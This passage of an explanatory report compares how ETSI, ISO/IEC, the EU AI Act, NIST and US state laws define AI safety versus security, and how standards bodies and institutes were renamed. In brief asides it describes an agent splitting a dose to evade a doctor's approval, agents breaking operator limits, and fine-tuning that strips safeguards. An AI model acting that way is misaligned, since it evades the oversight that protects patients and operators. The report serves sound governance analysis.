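- **Secure design:** raise awareness of threats (1), design for security as well as performance (2), evaluate threats and manage risks (3), enable human responsibility (4)
- **Secure development:** track and protect assets (5), secure the infrastructure (6), secure the supply chain (7), document data, models and prompts (8), test and evaluate (9)
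- **Secure deployment:** communicate with end-users and affected entities (10)
- **Secure maintenance:** provide updates and patches (11), monitor the system's behaviour (12)
- **Secure end of life:** dispose of data and models properly (13)

The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. This distinction is important for monitoring.

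ETSI describes AI security as "a subset of cybersecurity", but defines neither cybersecurity nor safety. The word "safety" appears in its definition of guardrails, which are constraints or rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour, "ensuring safety, reliability, and alignment with ethical or operational guidelines". This definition has almost no effect, because only one provision mentions guardrails, and it only recommends that developers include them in their documentation. The standard does not require anyone to build guardrails or show that they work.

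Other provisions contribute more to safety, although they don't mention it by name. Developers and operators shall ensure that systems withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure" as well as attacks. A child's record could be an unexpected input to a model trained on adults. Operators shall also tell users about the system's limitations and potential failure modes, so a doctor should be told that the model is unreliable for children. Because these requirements cover more than attacks, it is not obvious how they fit into a subset of cybersecurity, but none of them requires anyone to show that the system doesn't harm patients.

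The ETSI text says little about patients. Its category of "affected entities" covers people and technologies that need not use the system. It defines them as those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, which is probably a drafting mistake. The provisions mention them once, in a recommendation to support them during and after a cybersecurity incident, which would not include an overdose caused only by the system's inaccuracy.

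An earlier version, ETSI's TS 104 223, published under the same title in April 2025, had a slightly closer tie to safety because it listed the NIST framework among documents "necessary for the application" of its own text. This arguably brought in NIST's definition of "safe". The European Standard lists the NIST framework only as useful background. Between the two versions, the text went through consultation with national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026).

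The committee's remit is wider than this standard and includes threats that arise from the deployment of AI, as well as threats to AI systems. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow) lists a specification on the explicability and transparency of AI processing among the committee's projects. When ETSI (2026) announced the European Standard in January, it also announced a report that applies the principles to generative AI and focuses on issues including deepfakes, disinformation and copyright. Although the baseline treats securing AI as a branch of cybersecurity, the committee can evidently use "securing" to mean more than protecting systems from intruders.

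### Monitoring, from the text to the evidence

Principle 12, on monitoring a system's behaviour, comes closest to a check for unsafe behaviour in use. ETSI's guide to assessing systems against the standard, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to a British notice on Wired-Gov. The evidence in the right-hand column below is therefore inferred from the wording of each provision.

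| What principle 12 asks for | Force | Evidence an assessor would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Log system and user actions | Shall | Logs complete enough to reconstruct a chosen order, from the patient's record to the dose |
| Analyse logs for undesired outputs, anomalies and breaches | Should | A definition of "desired outputs", past analyses, and what staff did about the findings |
| Monitor the model's internal states where this could help security | Should | A reasoned decision on whether to do it, and any resulting records |
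| Monitor performance for changes "that could affect security" | Should | A baseline, later measurements and a threshold for raising the alarm |

Only logging is mandatory, so a hospital could comply by keeping complete logs that nobody reads. Those logs would help investigators after an overdose but would not prevent one.

If the hospital also follows the recommendations, it can catch some dangerous failures that no attacker caused. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting kidney values in a different unit and the model's doses double overnight. Staff who analyse the logs should notice the jump, though the first patients may already have received the wrong dose. The provision on log analysis mentions data drift, a gradual or sudden change in the data that a model receives, alongside poisoning.

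Monitoring of this kind would probably miss a model that has ordered overdoses for children since its first day, because there would be no break-in and no change in the logs. To find the error, the hospital would have to define "desired outputs" using dosing tables for children and compare the orders with them, which the standard leaves up to the hospital. Monitoring could also miss an agent that splits a large dose into two small orders to avoid a doctor's approval, since each order looks normal by itself. The provision on performance covers only changes that could affect security, so its wording does not cover a change that endangers patients but not the system.

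### The documents compared

| Document | What it protects | Against what | Can one be assessed against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Nothing directly; it supplies shared terms | – | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's own AI objectives | Risks that the organisation identifies | Yes, but the certificate covers the management system, not a product |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | People, property and the environment | Dangerous failures, including some caused by attacks | No, it is descriptive |
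| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (in draft in spring 2026) | As TR 5469 | As TR 5469 | Probably, against Part 1, together with existing functional safety standards |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | AI systems and their data | Mainly deliberate attacks | No, it is guidance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (formerly TS 104 223) | AI models, systems and their data | Cybersecurity threats, plus unexpected inputs and system failure | Yes, with TS 104 216 as the intended guide |

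## How the definitions shape compliance and research

Most of the frameworks and standards described so far are voluntary. Their definitions become binding when a law sets a similarly worded requirement and gives legal weight to a document that explains how to meet it. The European Union does this on the largest scale. A few US states do something similar, mostly by offering a defence to companies that follow a recognised framework.

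### Where the EU AI Act puts safety and security

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people. Cybersecurity covers resilience to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The article lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, much as NIST's catalogue does.

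An agent that breaks its operator's limits on its own initiative is not a third party, so the cybersecurity paragraph does not seem to cover such an incident. A regulator could still object on grounds of robustness, or under Article 14, which covers human oversight. It is also unclear whether a customer with a valid login who tricks the system counts as an unauthorised third party, and NIST's term "unauthorized use" is unclear in the same way.

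Safety matters when a company works out whether the high-risk rules apply, but it is not one of the three properties in Article 15. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, a system can count as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component of a product. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The preamble excludes components of critical infrastructure that serve only cybersecurity. Software that monitors water pressure can therefore be high-risk, while software that detects intruders in the same water company's network is not, at least on this ground, even though an intruder might be able to shut off the pumps.

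Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. This is closer to Guide 51's "tolerable" risk than to NIST's definition of "safe", and it is wider than both because it includes rights. It also limits how much a provider can benefit from specifying narrow conditions of use. If a hospital is likely to use a dosing model on children, the provider should consider the risks to them even if the instructions say "adults only".

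### One harmonised standard so far

The EU AI Act leaves harmonised standards to define words such as "appropriate". A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, so the committees writing these standards largely decide what "secure" will mean in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the subjects on which the Commission requested standards. Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity each have their own entry, but safety does not.

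The drafts follow the same division. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the risk-management draft covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, deals with attacks such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs, according to StandICT.eu's summary. An overdose caused by poisoned data would fall under both, but only the risk-management draft would plainly cover one caused by unrepresentative data. (Two other subjects on the Commission's list, accuracy and data quality, are relevant to it as well.)

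| Subject | Standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| Risk management, including safety (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. EN 18286 came out in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. The only harmonised standard therefore covers a company's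 processes, so a provider cannot yet get a presumption that its system is safe enough under Article 9 or secure enough under Article 15. Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor following ETSI's baseline provides one.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. A dosing system that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

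CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure, a measure they call exceptional and temporary. If a draft does well in its public enquiry, they can publish it without the usual formal vote and leave the comments for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A provider could thus build its compliance on a first edition that experts had already objected to. In Germany, the enquiry on the cybersecurity draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how these organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

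For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice from 2025, which gives no presumption of conformity. The code's "Safety and Security" chapter calls for a single framework from developers of the most capable models, covering both the harm a model could do and the protection of the model from theft. For high-risk systems, by contrast, the EU treats safety and security separately.

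### Legal credit in American states

Texas gives companies the clearest credit for following standards. One of the protections in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably qualify, though the act does not name it.

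The act gives companies limited credit for following NIST. A company that does so has a defence only if it also finds the violation. The act's main prohibitions concern intent, such as developing AI in order to incite self-harm, so an accidental overdose would probably not violate them. The profile also has no pass mark, so a court would have to decide what counts as substantial compliance with voluntary guidance.

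Under Colorado's 2024 act, a company that discovered and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The act was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, which NIST treats under "fair", not "safe" or "secure". The defence therefore required a company to manage AI risk in general, not just the risk of discrimination. Lawmakers postponed the start of the act to 30 June 2026 to leave time for changes, so a company would need to check the current statute before relying on this defence.

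Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) instead requires those who let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes account of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar document. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models gives no legal credit for following either document, but it uses "safety" very broadly. Its "critical safety incidents" include the theft of a model's weights if someone dies or is injured as a result. NIST would call the theft a security failure and the injury a safety failure.

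### How NIST turns "secure" into outcomes

A company that wants to show good practice needs more than a definition. For security, NIST is writing a detailed guide, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, or IR 8596, which has so far been published as a preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025). It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve and leaves the method open. The framework groups these outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

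For each outcome, the draft profile adds priorities and AI-specific considerations in three areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers preparing for attacks that use AI. One outcome is that an organisation protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its stored data. A hospital with a dosing model would apply this to training records, prompts and the model itself, as well as to patient files. It could then compare its current protection with the protection it wants and plan how to close the gap.

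The draft has no counterpart to "Safe". Megas and colleagues put everything beyond cybersecurity out of scope, although they acknowledge that AI can give "confident yet incorrect answers". They include data quality under "Secure", so a hospital that follows the profile might notice that its training data contain hardly any children. But it could achieve every outcome on the list without checking the doses its AI recommends.

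NIST gives security a long table of outcomes and is also preparing sets of specific controls for generative AI, predictive AI and agents. The nearest equivalent for safety is MEASURE 2.6 in the AI framework, which is stricter but only a single item. An organisation that relies on NIST will get far more help showing that its AI is secure than showing that it is safe. Sheh and Stanley's proposed companion profile for critical infrastructure might narrow the gap, since it would cover all seven trustworthiness characteristics.

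The profile itself may change. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and plans a fuller draft.

### From "safety institute" to "security institute"

Governments have also renamed their research bodies. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

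The institute was already doing most of this before the change, when it tested advanced models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, hacking ability and the strength of their safeguards. Afterwards it continued these tests and expanded its work on alignment. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million. Alignment hardly counts as security in NIST's sense, because a misaligned model can do harm without any unauthorised access.

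"Security" in the institute's name seems to mean the security of the country and the public, whereas NIST's definition concerns the security of the AI system. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent threatens national security even if nobody has breached the model.

The American change followed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that NIST's US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a different plan that kept "safety" in the name and left the duties largely the same. FedScoop saw the final name as a move away from "safety" but found the main role "more or less the same". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, also described the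 core mission as continuing.

In autumn 2026, after President Trump replaced "AI" with "SI", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under the remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to help improve the security of SI systems and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "safety" does not appear in the remit. Its opening points match the 2025 remit, as SSTI reproduced it, almost word for word.

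| | Name | Stated remit | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025 | "Safety" became "Security" | Drops bias and free speech, adds criminal misuse | Model testing continued; alignment research grew |
| US, 2025 | "Safety" disappeared | Security, national-security testing and competition with other countries | Model evaluations continued, with more on Chinese models |
| US, 2026 | "AI" became "Super Intelligence" | Nearly unchanged | The centre stopped publishing evaluations before the new name |

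The 2025 change in the United States was partly substantive. The original institute set out in 2024 to advance the science of AI safety and spread good safety practice, although by November of that year it was also leading a task force on national-security risks. The centre's current remit also includes looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed AI safety and AI fairness from the skills it sought in the institute's research partners, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". These edits, made before the institute was renamed, are probably the most direct sign of an effect on research.

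The bigger changes in 2026 had little to do with vocabulary. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and that officials recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. In late November, its page still featured an assessment, issued under the centre's old name, of a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June.

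In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies. By 10 September it had not released the framework, according to CBS News, so outsiders could not tell whether the tests also cover what an agent does without instructions. A test of hacking ability alone would not show this, because a model can be good at hacking and never do it uninstructed.

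### A proof about security

The term "secure" can frame research, as it does in a mathematical proof that NIST (2026) announced on 9 June. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed that if a system of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and has proofs that can be checked mechanically, some true statements cannot be proved within it. NIST concludes that organisations should move to a security model of continuous monitoring and updating for AI.

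The announcement is about security, but the advice could serve safety too, provided that organisations also monitor for failures without an attacker.

### Should the two terms stay apart?

The case for treating safety and security separately starts with their different methods. Security engineers assume an intelligent opponent who looks for the weakest point and adapts to each defence, so they test a system by attacking it. Safety engineers mostly deal with faults and mistakes that do not adapt, and they can often estimate how frequently these occur. If one order in a million results in a lethal dose, a hospital that places 100,000 orders a year should expect one about every ten years. An attacker who knows the trigger can produce one every day, so the safety estimate is almost no guide to security.

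Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers have adopted the terms of safety engineering without its methods, and have conflated safety with security and alignment. She recommends first specifying an "operational design domain", a term from driverless cars for the conditions in which a system should work. This would establish what NIST's phrase "under defined conditions" means for a given system. Without it, a claim that a chatbot is safe is close to meaningless, because nobody has specified the use.

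Assessing safety under specified conditions has limits for general-purpose models, because attackers do not stay within those conditions and people use the models for things the developer never listed. These limits do not justify calling such a model safe without specifying conditions.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin et al., 2025) also calls for a clear boundary, so that researchers and policymakers know which problem they are working on. But it accepts that a security breach can cause a safety failure and that a safety failure can cause a security breach. This is the main argument for treating the two together. An overdose harms a patient whether or not a hacker caused it, and two teams that each look after one cause can both miss a failure that involves both.

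The same weakness can also appear with or without an attacker. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and its safeguards largely stopped working. Further training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them, but less. The models are old, but the experiment shows why a developer that retests the safeguards after every round of training could catch both sabotage and accidental damage.

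Defenders of separation can answer that a shared defence still needs two tests, since safeguards that survive ordinary retraining may fail against someone trying to break them. A defence can also improve security while reducing safety, or the reverse. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. I think this supports treating safety and security together, because a team responsible only for keeping intruders out has little reason to consider who else the door might stop.

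Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, call for managing the two together, but they also criticize the inconsistent definitions and propose a common framework to distinguish them. Their position is therefore compatible with most of what Khlaaf and Lin want. They disagree with Khlaaf and Lin less about what the terms mean than about who should be responsible for cases that fall between safety and security. ISO/IEC is moving partly towards joint work with its draft on how security threats affect functional safety.

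There is little evidence on whether the definitions change research. The American institute's name changed along with the administration, its leadership and its priorities, so its output cannot be used to isolate the effect of the word "safety". The British case is slightly more informative because alignment research grew under a "security" label. This suggests that a name need not determine what an institute studies, but it is only one case, and more money or more capable models could explain the growth.
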